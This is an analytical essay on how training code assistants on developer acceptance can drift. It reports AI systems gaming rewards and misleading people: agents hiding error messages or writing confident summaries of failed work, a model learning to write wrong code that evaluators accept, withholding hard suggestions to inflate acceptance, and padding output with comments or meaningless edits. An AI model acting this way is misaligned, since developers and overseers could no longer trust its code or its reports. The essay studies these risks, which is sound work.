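Gao and colleagues needed more human judgments than they could afford to collect, so they used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences between pairs of answers, then optimized a language model against each proxy. As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

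They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gain in the gold score, R, followed these curves:

Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The gold score peaks at a distance d = α/2β from the original model, where α describes the early benefit of optimization and β describes how quickly that benefit declines. At twice that distance, the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mostly to extremal Goodhart. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so a company could optimize against them further before doing harm. A penalty for moving away from the original model had much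 the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

Later work found similar behaviour in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the RL curve to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a chat model began saying goodbye repeatedly when trained with a heavy weight on users' "love" reactions, but not with a moderate weight.

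More feedback allows a company to optimize further, but only slightly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the improvement that training can achieve with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K. Leaving out constants, the limit grows in proportion to:

√min(log M, K)

Going much beyond K = log M therefore risks over-optimization. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gold score closely followed the predicted curve. By this formula, 400 million comparisons would allow only about 25% more improvement than 300,000. The curve kept its shape when about a third of the preference labels were wrong, but those errors were random, unlike the errors that result when many developers miss the same mistake.

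These curves describe the gap between a reward model and the judgments it imitates. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, the curves don't cover the gap between those judgments and what people want, because the gold model in their experiment is right by definition. For a code assistant, that second gap includes every false acceptance.

Both gaps affect Augment's reward model, while Cursor's live training avoids much of the first by using fresh responses. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same amount of optimization into k rounds, with fresh judgments in each, should raise the final gold score by βd log k. But fresh judgments can't correct a mistake that developers keep missing. Cursor's frequent updates also have no natural end, so the company has to decide when further optimization would do harm.

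### Judging work from what is visible

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a theory of the gap between human judgments and reality. In its model, an AI system does some work and a person sees only part of what happened. The person forms a belief about the rest and bases their feedback on it. Ordinary RLHF then trains the system to maximize how good its work looks to that person.

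In one example, an agent has to install two pieces of software, and the person sees only a log. The agent can make a command discard its error messages. If the second installation fails visibly, the person marks the agent down. If the log contains nothing about that installation, the person has to guess whether the agent never tried it or tried and hid the failure. When the person thinks hiding is unlikely, training teaches the agent to hide errors.

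Suspicion can cause a different problem. In another example, the software prints nothing when an installation succeeds, and the person would rather not read a long log. If the person tends to take silence to mean the agent skipped the work, the agent learns to print the log anyway.

Lang and colleagues call these failures deceptive inflation and overjustification. In deceptive inflation, the work looks better and overestimation (the average amount by which it looks better than it is) rises. In overjustification, underestimation (the average amount by which the work looks worse than it is) falls, but the work gets worse. Neither definition requires an intent to deceive.

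Their main theorem compares an agent whose work looks as good as possible with one whose work is as good as possible. If neither agent is the best by the other's standard, the agent optimized for appearance must show at least one of the two failures. The reason is short:

1. The agent optimized for appearance looks better than the other agent, but its work is worse.
2. The difference between how its work looks and how good it is must therefore be larger.
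3. That difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so either overestimation has risen or underestimation has fallen.

The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log and that training finds the best possible strategy, which real training may not do. It also assumes that the person doesn't know the agent's strategy. A perfect reasoner who did know it would allow for hidden errors, which would close the gap between appearance and reality. Developers may partly close this gap as they learn how a tool tends to behave.

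More feedback of the same kind doesn't always help. If the agent discards error messages and the installation succeeds, the log looks the same as it does after an ordinary success. Even with unlimited feedback and exact knowledge of the person's beliefs, the training system could not determine how much the person objects to hiding errors.

The theory fits coding agents most directly, because they run many commands that a developer may never read. It can also apply to inline completions if anything the developer doesn't check counts as unseen. The developer can see the whole suggestion but not how it behaves when it runs, and programmers sometimes accept a suggestion before checking it.

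### Four drifts to look for

The acceptance formula, together with the choice of whether to show a suggestion, points to four ways in which a model could drift.

The model could learn to make incorrect code look right. This would raise a0 by making mistakes harder to see, such as a wrong boundary condition in conventionally structured code. An agent could also learn to hide errors or write a confident summary of work that failed.

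A model trained on acceptance could learn to offer whatever is easy to accept. Short, familiar lines take little effort to check and are often correct, so offering more of them may raise both c and a1. The accepted code may then contain fewer errors but save the developer less work. The formula has no term for usefulness, so it would show only an improvement.

A code assistant trained on acceptance could learn to conform to what developers already believe, because those beliefs affect which suggestions they accept. A developer who misunderstands how a function works may reject a correct suggestion that contradicts their belief and accept a wrong one that fits it. In that situation, the acceptance rate for wrong suggestions (a0) is higher than the rate for correct ones (a1), which makes J negative. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, a negative J makes wrong answers more common.

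Finally, the assistant could learn to withhold suggestions. Suppose it shows 100 suggestions and developers accept 42. Twenty of them are difficult ones with a 10% chance of acceptance, and developers accept two of those. If the assistant stops showing those twenty, developers accept 40 out of 80, so the acceptance rate rises from 42% to 50% although no suggestion has improved. Under the rewards in Cursor's example, which has a 25% threshold, the total reward also rises, from 17 to 20. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a similar drift in legal reasoning models as "strategic abstention", where the proxy reward climbed while the true reward stayed flat. Withholding suggestions spares developers some interruptions, but it also removes the two they would have accepted and any correct ones among the other eighteen.

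## Do assistants learn to write wrong code that looks right?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RL can make a model's wrong code more convincing to people. They asked evaluators to judge programs that DeepSeek-Coder-7B, which is small and old by current standards, wrote before and after RL. Their result is the most direct evidence for this kind of drift, although the reward was only a stand-in for human approval and the model was not part of a product.

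### Training on a weak check

The model wrote programs to solve problems from APPS, a collection of programming puzzles with an average of 34 tests per puzzle. Each test runs the program on one input and checks the output. Wen and colleagues counted a program as correct only if it passed every test.

Wen and colleagues wanted a reward that reflected how people judge code, but they had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people mostly judged programs by trying a few simple tests of their own, 2.4 on average. The researchers therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the puzzle. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts. Full correctness had a weaker correlation with people's verdicts, at 0.49.

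Ten computer science or electronic engineering students, all experienced in Python, then judged both versions' programs for 250 puzzles. They had up to ten minutes for each program, could run it on their own inputs, and did not know which version had written it. A fully confident verdict earned $9 if it was right and $1 if it was wrong.

After the training, the share of programs that evaluators approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, although the share that were correct hardly changed. The evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. False acceptance, the a0 in the acceptance formula, rose from 29.6% to 47.9% on puzzles that both versions got wrong. Since approvals and errors rose by almost the same amount while correctness hardly changed, almost all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs.

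The evaluators put in at least as much effort as before, spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. Nine of the ten still made more errors than before. With so few people, the increase in errors barely reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049).

### How the programs got past the evaluators

Before the training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, a wrong program could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests. The model had never seen those tests, and Wen and colleagues suggest it may have learned to predict them. A simpler explanation is that any program that works on easy inputs will pass most easy tests, whoever writes them.

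The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions, the small named pieces programmers usually divide a task into, and more complicated branching. On one puzzle, the earlier version's program passed 58.1% of the APPS tests and the trained model's program only 32.6%. But the earlier program had a clear structure, and evaluators could see that it left out one of the conditions. They struggled to follow the trained model's program, so they wrote three tests instead, all of which it passed.

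Evaluators often began by looking for familiar mistakes, such as code that reads past the end of a list. In one puzzle, the program must decide whether a cinema clerk who starts with no cash can give change to everyone in a queue for 25-rouble tickets, where each person holds a 25-, 50- or 100-rouble note. The earlier version's program looked two places back in the queue without checking that two people had already been served, and evaluators easily caught this. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it had no such obvious mistake and passed all five of the evaluators' tests.

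Wen and colleagues then repeated the training with a reward for passing every APPS test, and had people judge the results on 160 of the puzzles. This time correctness rose, and false acceptance rose much less than under the weak reward. The evaluators' confidence also became a better guide to whether they were right. This comparison suggests that the weak check, rather than RL itself, was the main cause.

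A probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, also did little better than guessing at detecting the wrong programs in this experiment. A similar probe had detected flawed code almost perfectly in earlier work, in which researchers deliberately trained a model to write such code in response to a trigger.

### How much of the effect came from the setup?

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll tried to build on this work and found problems in its code. They published their critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), in the blog track of ICLR, the machine learning conference that had accepted the original paper.

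In the programming task, the training software kept only the first 384 tokens of each prompt, which cut off part of the text in 30% to 35% of cases, depending on how Chandna and colleagues counted. A model that has not seen the whole problem may be unable to solve it but still pass the two easiest tests. The software also limited programs to 384 tokens. A longer program would have lost its ending and probably its reward, so the limit itself may have encouraged dense code that people found hard to read.

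Chandna and colleagues tried to replicate only the paper's other task, in which a model answers questions about long stories and argues for its answers. The problems were more severe in that task. The software cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model never received the story.

When Chandna and colleagues used the full stories, a newer model and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer, RL raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they restored the missing-text problems but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward did not rise at the expense of accuracy the way it had in the original setup. The original result therefore seems to have depended on more than the missing text. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain a model on the programming task.

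False acceptance rose much less in the run that rewarded full correctness. Wen and colleagues say that only the reward changed, so the same token limits should have applied, and those limits alone probably can't explain the larger rise under the weak reward. They could still have made the weak reward more harmful, by giving the model many puzzles on which it could pass only the easy tests.

The evidence on code supports only a modest claim, that rewarding a small model for passing the kind of check people make can lead it to write wrong programs that people accept more often. The finding about easy tests is the most secure, because it follows directly from the reward, and the finding about dense code is the most doubtful. The size of the effect is uncertain, and there appears to be no published replication on programming.

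The evaluators also worked under different conditions from developers using a code assistant. They spent about nine minutes on each program, while the Copilot users who put off checking typically accepted a suggestion within about two seconds. But developers know their own projects, usually see much less code at a time, and may find a mistake later when they run the code.

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They wrote that this has already happened in production systems optimized on feedback from users, which they distinguish from feedback from paid annotators. Acceptance is feedback from users, so their criticism of the experiment gives no reason to think acceptance training is safer.

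### How well do developers catch wrong code?

The more mistakes developers miss, the more training on their acceptance can reward convincing ones. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, gave each of 86 Python programmers ten short functions with assertions written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that states what should be true of a result and raises an error if it is not. The programmers judged whether each assertion was correct.

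They judged about 74% of the correct assertions correctly but only 49% of the wrong ones, which is about chance. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. In the acceptance formula, a1 was 74% and a0 was 51%. Training on verdicts like these would still favour correct answers, but an incorrect answer would be rewarded about half the time.

One of their examples contains a mistake that is easy to miss. A function checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold. The assertion that checks its result compares the numbers in pairs, but it skips every pair with equal values, when it should skip only the comparison of a number with itself. Two equal numbers have a difference of zero, so the assertion can reject a correct result.

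Written explanations did not improve the programmers' accuracy overall. Poor explanations led to worse judgments than accurate ones, and made programmers more confident than no explanation did. Coding agents usually explain their changes, so their explanations could become a way to win approval for wrong code. The 49% does not estimate how often developers miss mistakes in daily work, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old, wrote the assertions, and Kaufman and colleagues chose functions for which they had both a correct assertion and one with a logical error.

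Security flaws are particularly easy to miss because insecure code often runs and gives the right output. For *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, most of them students, five security-related tasks. Thirty-three could use an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex model. In a database task, 36% of those with the assistant wrote code that was open to SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in ordinary input, compared with 7% of those without it.

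On every task, the people with the assistant were on average more confident that their answers were secure. One of them wrote tests for a function that signs messages, saw the code pass, and submitted an insecure answer. However, the assistant made no large difference to security on one of the five tasks, and the combined reduction in security across all five narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

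A newer study with professional developers found no significant difference in security between code written with an assistant and code written without one. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 developers work on one Java task with Copilot, which ran on GPT-4o at the time, and another without it. On the harder task, 20 of the 22 developers with Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of the 22 without it. None of the developers wrote a fully secure solution to either task.

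The developers knew that the researchers would evaluate security, but few recognised the problem. They rated their solution as insecure after only three of the 44 tasks done with Copilot and eight of the 44 done without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Only two developers deliberately mentioned security in their prompts to Copilot. When Mousavi and colleagues later asked Copilot to review the code for security, it corrected 13 of 14 cases in which the code used an outdated encryption protocol or did not specify a version. Copilot could write safer code than it had first offered, but if developers do not notice the difference, acceptance training does not reward a model for offering the safer version first.

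Developers also report doing little security checking in everyday use. In *Tab, Tab, Bug*, Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 385 people, including 241 professional developers, about next edit suggestions. Although 81.1% of the developers had noticed security problems in these suggestions, only 12.3% explicitly checked for them, and 32.0% skimmed the suggestions or rarely examined them closely.

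### When there is too much code to read

Coding agents can produce more code than a developer has time to read. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who used coding agents in August and September 2026. Of these, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up, 55% found large or multi-file changes hard to review, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Many also said they often received plausible but incorrect output (39%) or work the agent called complete when parts were missing or broken (41%). The sample was not representative, and people can report only the mistakes they noticed.

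Some developers do not read all the code an agent writes. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, while others skimmed the agent's summary or trusted it when they did not know the technology. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, because every line "looked legit". At least one participant still read and approved every line. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

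Wen and colleagues' evaluators also relied on tests, which is how they came to accept wrong programs. With a coding agent, the check can be even weaker, because the agent may run the tests itself and the developer may look only at the results it reports.

An agent's actions may receive even less attention than its code. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of respondents often approved at least one type of action, such as using the internet or running a destructive command, without looking closely. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% did so, not significantly lower than the 67% among everyone else. Some actions leave no trace in the finished code, so reading it carefully would not reveal them. Lang and colleagues modelled a similar situation, in which a person rewards work after seeing only part of what happened.

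Code review records also suggest that people are reviewing code less closely. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The added pull requests were larger, each reviewer handled about twice as many, and human reviewers increasingly approved them without comment.

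*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human comments per thousand changed lines have fallen by about half since early 2024, based on tens of thousands of pull requests per quarter. Comments also became rarer on pull requests with no trace of AI. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79.0% of the merged open-source pull requests written by a person with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Fewer comments could also mean the code had fewer faults, so none of these figures directly measures how many mistakes reviewers missed.

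Large changes make mistakes harder to find. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites earlier research in which human reviewers were less able to detect defects in them. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI agents that look for bugs in other people's code, and they also detected fewer bugs in larger changes. The agents' odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines as when finding it required running the code or knowing the rest of the project.

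Some evidence points the other way. At the company He and colleagues studied, developers did not reverse a larger share of changes or make more fixes after merging them. Both figures should eventually have risen if reviewers had been letting through many more serious mistakes, although they include only mistakes that someone found. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

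Reviewers can also refuse a change they cannot follow. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) lists excessive size among the three most common reasons for rejecting agents' pull requests. An agent trained on those rejections would learn to make smaller changes, which are easier to check. Acceptance training would push towards large, unreadable changes only if developers approved them more often than small ones.

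### Has a deployed assistant drifted this way?

No public evidence appears to show that acceptance training has made a deployed code assistant's mistakes more convincing. Such a change would probably not be visible in the figures that companies publish, because mistakes that developers miss don't lower those figures. To detect it, a company would need to compare how often developers accept wrong code from versions released before and after the training. It would also need a stronger check than the developers' own judgment to identify the wrong code. Neither GitHub nor Cursor appears to have published such a comparison.

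The convincing mistakes that developers reported to Wu and colleagues do not fill this gap, because models make such mistakes without any acceptance training and the survey did not compare agents by how companies had trained them. Chandna and colleagues wrote that user feedback had led production systems to mislead people, but they did not name a code assistant. The better-documented cases of harm from user feedback involve chat models trained on thumbs-up ratings.

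The risk probably differs between products. Composer's simulated training rewards correct code, which makes it closer to Wen and colleagues' run with the full set of tests. Cursor has described no such reward for Tab, so Tab has less protection against learning to make convincing mistakes. But Tab's suggestions are usually short enough to read in full, so a mistake is less likely to go unnoticed.

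## Do assistants learn to offer whatever is easiest to accept?

Short suggestions are quicker to check and have fewer places to go wrong. Suppose each line an assistant writes has an independent 90% chance of being right, and the developer accepts a suggestion only if every line is right. The developer then accepts a single line 90% of the time and a five-line block only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). With the rewards in Cursor's example, the average reward is 0.65 for the single line and 0.34 for the block, so training would teach the model to stop after one line.

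The longer suggestion may still give the developer more code:

| Lines suggested | Chance of acceptance | Average lines accepted per suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 59% | 3.0 |
| 10 | 35% | 3.5 |
| 20 | 12% | 2.4 |

If the company counted accepted lines instead of accepted suggestions, the best length for a suggestion would be nine or ten lines, and developers would reject more than 60% of what they saw. Neither measure includes the time developers spend reading suggestions.

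Training on acceptance also favours obvious code. A line that closes a file might have a 95% chance of acceptance, and a line containing a difficult calculation a 50% chance. The developer probably needs more help with the calculation, but the closing line has almost three times the expected reward (0.70 against 0.25). A model that completes code at the cursor can't choose what the developer is working on, but it can stop before the difficult line. A model that suggests edits elsewhere in the file can also choose which edit to offer.

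### Ranking suggestions by predicted acceptance

In a study of when to show suggestions, Mozannar and colleagues tested whether a model trained to predict acceptance favours short suggestions. They trained it on the text of prompts and suggestions in Copilot logs from 535 programmers at Microsoft. The model rated an accepted suggestion higher than a rejected one about 70% of the time.

They then took 164 Python problems, each with a written description (a docstring) and a correct solution. The median solution was seven lines long. They cut each solution off after every token and had the model rate all the resulting pieces. Every piece was correct as far as it went, so ideally the model would rate the complete solution highest.

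When the prompt included the first few lines of the solution, the top-rated piece ended within the first fifth of the solution for over 60 of the 164 problems. If length had no effect on the ratings, this would have happened for about 33. For at least 40 problems, the top-rated piece was a single token. When the prompt contained only the docstring, the top-rated pieces varied almost evenly in length, with no bias towards either short pieces or complete solutions.

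Mozannar and colleagues pointed out that the model had learned only from Copilot's suggestions, so it could have picked up the bias from a tool that tended to show short ones. They also warned that the numerical summaries of text the model used as input might have biased its ratings.

The preference for single tokens also looks doubtful because of how a fuller version of the predictor rated them. When the researchers applied it to sessions from their earlier study of 21 programmers, it rated lone brackets and punctuation marks among the suggestions most likely to fail. They guessed that programmers had not noticed such small suggestions. A model trained on real responses would therefore probably not shrink its suggestions to one symbol.

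Mozannar and colleagues showed that a reward learned from real accepts and rejects can score a fragment higher than the complete code. They ranked pieces of existing solutions, and did not train a code model on the ratings or ask programmers to work with the results. Their experiment therefore doesn't establish that optimizing the acceptance rate produces shorter and typically less useful suggestions, which is the finding De Moor and colleagues cite it for.

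### Do developers accept short suggestions more often?

In everyday use, length makes less difference than the simple calculation implies. Jiang and colleagues found no significant difference in length between accepted and rejected suggestions. Developers tended to accept suggestions more often when they had been receiving longer ones over the previous week.

*Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (Dunay, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) reports that after Meta added multi-line suggestions to CodeCompose, its in-house assistant, developers accepted about 29% of both single-line and multi-line suggestions. Multi-line suggestions made up only 16% of those displayed but 42% of the characters developers accepted. Since the acceptance rates were about equal, these shares imply that accepted multi-line suggestions were, on average, nearly four times as long as accepted single-line ones. Acceptance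 rate alone does not show this difference.

After Meta introduced multi-line suggestions and made them faster, the number of characters developers accepted rose from 9% to 13% of the number they typed. It reached 17% with a newer model. The contribution from single-line suggestions initially fell from 9% to 8%, so multi-line suggestions had replaced little of it.

The equal acceptance rates do not show that developers are indifferent to length. Meta offered multi-line suggestions only when a developer asked for them or in selected places, such as the end of a function or after the first line of a new one. Long suggestions may be unusually likely to be right in those places. A model that gets one line right is also probably more likely to get the neighbouring lines right. Both effects would weaken the advantage of short suggestions, but a model trained on acceptance could still get more suggestions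 accepted by stopping early wherever its later lines were uncertain.

### GitHub's move away from acceptance rate

The most direct account of this problem in a product is GitHub's *The road to better completions*, from October 2025. GitHub had optimized the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. It later realized that focusing heavily on acceptance could favour many short, simple suggestions, which developers said did not reflect their needs. GitHub then began to optimize for other measures as well, including the number of suggested characters that developers accept and keep.

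The new model increased accepted-and-retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. If GitHub showed the same number of suggestions as before, developers kept about 7% more characters from each one they accepted. The new model also had 35% lower latency, so the change of measures can't account for all of the improvement. But both figures rose, so GitHub did not have to lower the acceptance rate to get more lasting code into developers' files.

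GitHub's account is good evidence that the company saw the problem in its own product, but not of how large the problem was, because GitHub did not publish the length of Copilot's suggestions before and after the change. It is also unclear how GitHub had optimized for acceptance. Choosing between models and hiding unpromising suggestions could both have favoured short suggestions without any RL on developers' responses.

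Other makers of code assistants also measure how much code developers accept. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) uses the share of all written code that comes from completions as its main measure, alongside acceptance rate. In *The Golden Metrics*, a post for the code-assistant company Codeium, Nick proposed "characters per opportunity", the average number of characters a developer accepts each time the assistant could make a suggestion. He accused a competitor, Tabnine, of raising its acceptance rate with single-line suggestions, but gave no data on Tabnine's suggestions.

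Characters per opportunity is a count of characters, and a model can produce more of them without adding anything useful. This weakens Nick's further argument that nobody could substantially raise the metric without improving the product.

### Padding suggestions with comments

An early version of GitHub's new model learned to offer whatever was easiest to accept. During RL, it over-optimized for longer completions and added too many comments, which GitHub called reward hacking. Comments are notes for human readers that have no effect when the program runs, so they make a completion longer with little risk of breaking the code. A developer who wants the code may accept the comments along with it. GitHub then added penalties for unnecessary comments.

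GitHub said its reward aimed for quality, relevance and helpfulness, but did not publish a formula. The padding may therefore have come from a grader that scored longer answers higher, rather than from a direct reward for retained characters. GitHub's next model learned to write overly long suggestions after the company moved away from a measure that could favour very short ones.

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a technical report from Microsoft, describes a similar problem with a different reward. The team wanted its model to propose several edits in one response more often, so it tried adding a bonus for this. In one version, two edits added 0.1 to the reward, three or more added 0.2, and a single edit subtracted 0.1. The bonus applied only if a grader had scored the response at 0.7 or higher, but the model still learned to get the bonus by making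 meaningless edits, such as adding trivial comments.

The team compared nine candidate models trained with such bonuses and nine trained without them. The median number of edits per response was 1.41 with the bonus and 1.33 without. A language model judged the edits against records of developers' earlier decisions. It rated 30.7% of the edits acceptable with the bonus and 34.4% without. The groups also differed in other ways, so the bonus may not explain the whole gap. The team dropped the bonus and left the grader to judge whether extra edits were worthwhile.

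Researchers outside GitHub have guarded against the same problem. *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* (2026) includes a reward based on the number of lines, because the model could otherwise receive undeserved rewards for extra lines.

Cursor's unpublished reward for Tab accounts for the size of a suggestion, which may stop the model from always choosing the shortest one. A reward that grew in direct proportion to length would instead encourage longer suggestions.

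### Accepting a promising start

The Microsoft team later had the opposite problem when it tried to handle both inline completions and edits with its editing model alone. The number of suggestions each user accepted fell by 22%, and the number of accepted characters still in the file after 30 seconds fell by 19%. The model's inline suggestions were also shorter. The team suspected that developers were accepting a promising start, then rewriting or removing it because the rest was missing.

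The team had a language model rewrite 908 short or incomplete examples as complete suggestions, then included each rewritten example ten times in the training data. The team also added a grader that gave no reward for incomplete suggestions, such as a test that checks nothing or a function's opening line without its body. A complete suggestion could still earn a reward if it was shorter than the reference answer.

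Developers' decisions influenced the reward in this part of the training indirectly, because the team had revised its main grader over 24 rounds to agree better with records of what developers accepted and dismissed. But the editing model had been given little training in completing code at the cursor, which is a simpler explanation for its short suggestions than that it learned to offer whatever was easiest to accept.

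The later A/B tests better show what acceptance can miss. When the team replaced the old pair of models with the retrained one, accepted suggestions per user rose by 2.9%, which could easily be due to chance, but retained characters after 30 seconds fell by 13.3%, a clear decline. Anyone tracking only accepted suggestions would have missed it. In a separate test that also changed how the editor displayed suggestions, retained characters fell by 3.3%, small enough to be due to chance. Microsoft deployed that version.

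One of the display changes resembles what the GitHub engineers warned about, cutting suggestions in half. The editor showed the most relevant part of a suggestion as soon as it arrived and revealed the rest gradually. When the team turned this feature off, developers accepted 10.2% fewer suggestions, but retained characters fell by only 1.3%, with a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. This may be because gradual display led developers to accept in several steps what they would otherwise have accepted at once. It may still have made the code easier to read, which neither figure measures.

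### When a short suggestion is better

Mozannar and colleagues proposed judging a suggestion by the time it saves. If a rejected suggestion gives the developer no help, the expected saving is:

chance of acceptance × (time to write the code − time to edit the suggestion) − time to check it − time spent waiting

Suppose a line takes ten seconds to write and two seconds to check, accepted code needs no editing, and suggestions appear instantly. A single line with a 90% chance of being right saves seven seconds on average. A five-line block saves 19.5 seconds, although developers accept it less often. But five single lines, offered one after another, save 35 seconds, because a mistake in one doesn't make the developer reject the other four.

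The comparison changes if every suggestion also wastes time by breaking the developer's concentration. If that loss is more than about four seconds per suggestion, the block saves more time than the five separate lines. Developers can also accept a block and fix the one bad line, which makes blocks more useful than this calculation assumes. The acceptance rate for single lines is 90% in every case, so a company can't use it to decide which design is better.

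Developers' comments at Meta were also mixed. Some disliked the way multi-line suggestions moved their existing code around. One said the first lines were often quite good, but the suggestion then became "a bit too ambitious" and continued with code they did not want. A shorter suggestion would have been better in those cases. Others praised multi-line suggestions for writing whole functions and repetitive code, and fewer than 0.1% of users turned them off. Dunay and colleagues acknowledged that some people may prefer a series of single-line suggestions, depending on how they work.

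Speed is another reason to keep suggestions short. Even after Meta's improvements, the median multi-line suggestion took 750 milliseconds to arrive, compared with 280 for a single line, and a developer who kept typing would never see it. GitHub shortened the responses of its next-edit model in November 2025, partly for speed. The acceptance rate rose, but GitHub had also improved the training data and made the model suggest edits less often, so the shorter responses may have contributed little.

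The best length for a suggestion therefore depends on the model's confidence in the next lines. *R-U-SURE?* (2023) treats several samples from the model as guesses at what the developer might want, then cuts the suggestion to the length with the highest expected usefulness. It can offer a longer block when the samples agree, but if they diverge after two lines, stopping there is likely to save the developer time.

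## Do assistants learn to go along with the developer?

An assistant can copy the style and habits of the surrounding code, build on a developer's mistaken assumption, or carry out a request it should question. Training on user acceptance could reward all three, although developers often want the assistant to conform in some of these ways.

Developers usually welcome code that matches the rest of the project, because it is quicker to check and easier to maintain. In their study of what predicts acceptance, Jiang and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which developers expected generated code to match their own style. GitHub deliberately rewards its completion model for following the project's style. But a project's style can include bad habits. If none of the existing functions check their input, a new function that doesn't check its input will match the project's style.

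Mistaken assumptions are more dangerous because they can lead developers to accept the wrong answer. A developer who wrongly blames a database query for a slow web page may accept a faster query and reject a suggestion to shrink the oversized image that is the real cause.

A developer who rejects a comment is not always mistaken. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examines 17,500 comments from CodeRabbit, an AI code reviewer, that developers rejected. In 23.7% of cases the developer had chosen the criticised design on purpose, and in 18.3% they preferred to write the code another way. A reviewer that learned from these rejections would respect developers' intentions more, but it might stop raising valid objections.

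Rewarding acceptance can also favour doing what the developer asks over explaining why it is unnecessary. Suppose a developer asks an assistant to tidy up code that is already tidy, and has a 70% chance of accepting a harmless renaming. Under the rewards in Cursor's example, the renaming earns 0.45 on average and leaving the code alone earns 0. Rewarding edits that persist would not change this much, because a harmless renaming will probably stay in the file. The incentive disappears only if developers get tired of reviewing pointless changes and start rejecting them.

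### Copying flaws from the surrounding code

Code models copied mistakes from surrounding code before companies trained them on developers' responses. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave models the beginning of a correct program, then reversed one operator in it, for example by changing a plus to a minus. One model's completed programs passed all the tests 54.9% of the time with the original beginning, but only 3.1% with the altered one. That was worse than the 9.3% it achieved from the task description alone.

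This test is harsh, because a model that can only add code after a mistake may have no natural way to repair it. The models are also very old. But they were trained only to predict text and code, so their failures can't have come from training on human approval.

Current agents can edit any file and run the program, yet they still copy flaws. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed a security-critical piece of code from real C and C++ projects and asked agents to write it again. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions, one where similar code elsewhere in the project was secure and one where it was not. The researchers then ran an input known to trigger the original flaw.

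All five agents wrote secure code less often when the similar code was insecure than when it was secure, by an average of 35.4 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%. In one task, it copied a data-size check when the neighbouring file had one and left it out when the file did not. These tasks had no neutral version, so the average gap combines the harm from bad examples with the help from good ones.

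To separate the two, a second experiment had agents write small web applications either alone or next to finished applications that they did not need to use. Insecure neighbouring applications lowered the share of correct and secure applications by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. The effect was therefore much smaller when the task did not depend on the existing code.

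Instructions changed how much the agents copied from the surrounding code. Asking them to follow the project's style widened the gap between secure and insecure surroundings in the C and C++ tasks for every agent. Warning them not to bring in bugs from existing code narrowed it. In the web tasks, however, the warning also reduced the benefit of secure surrounding code, so the agents seem to have copied less of everything instead of avoiding only the flaws.

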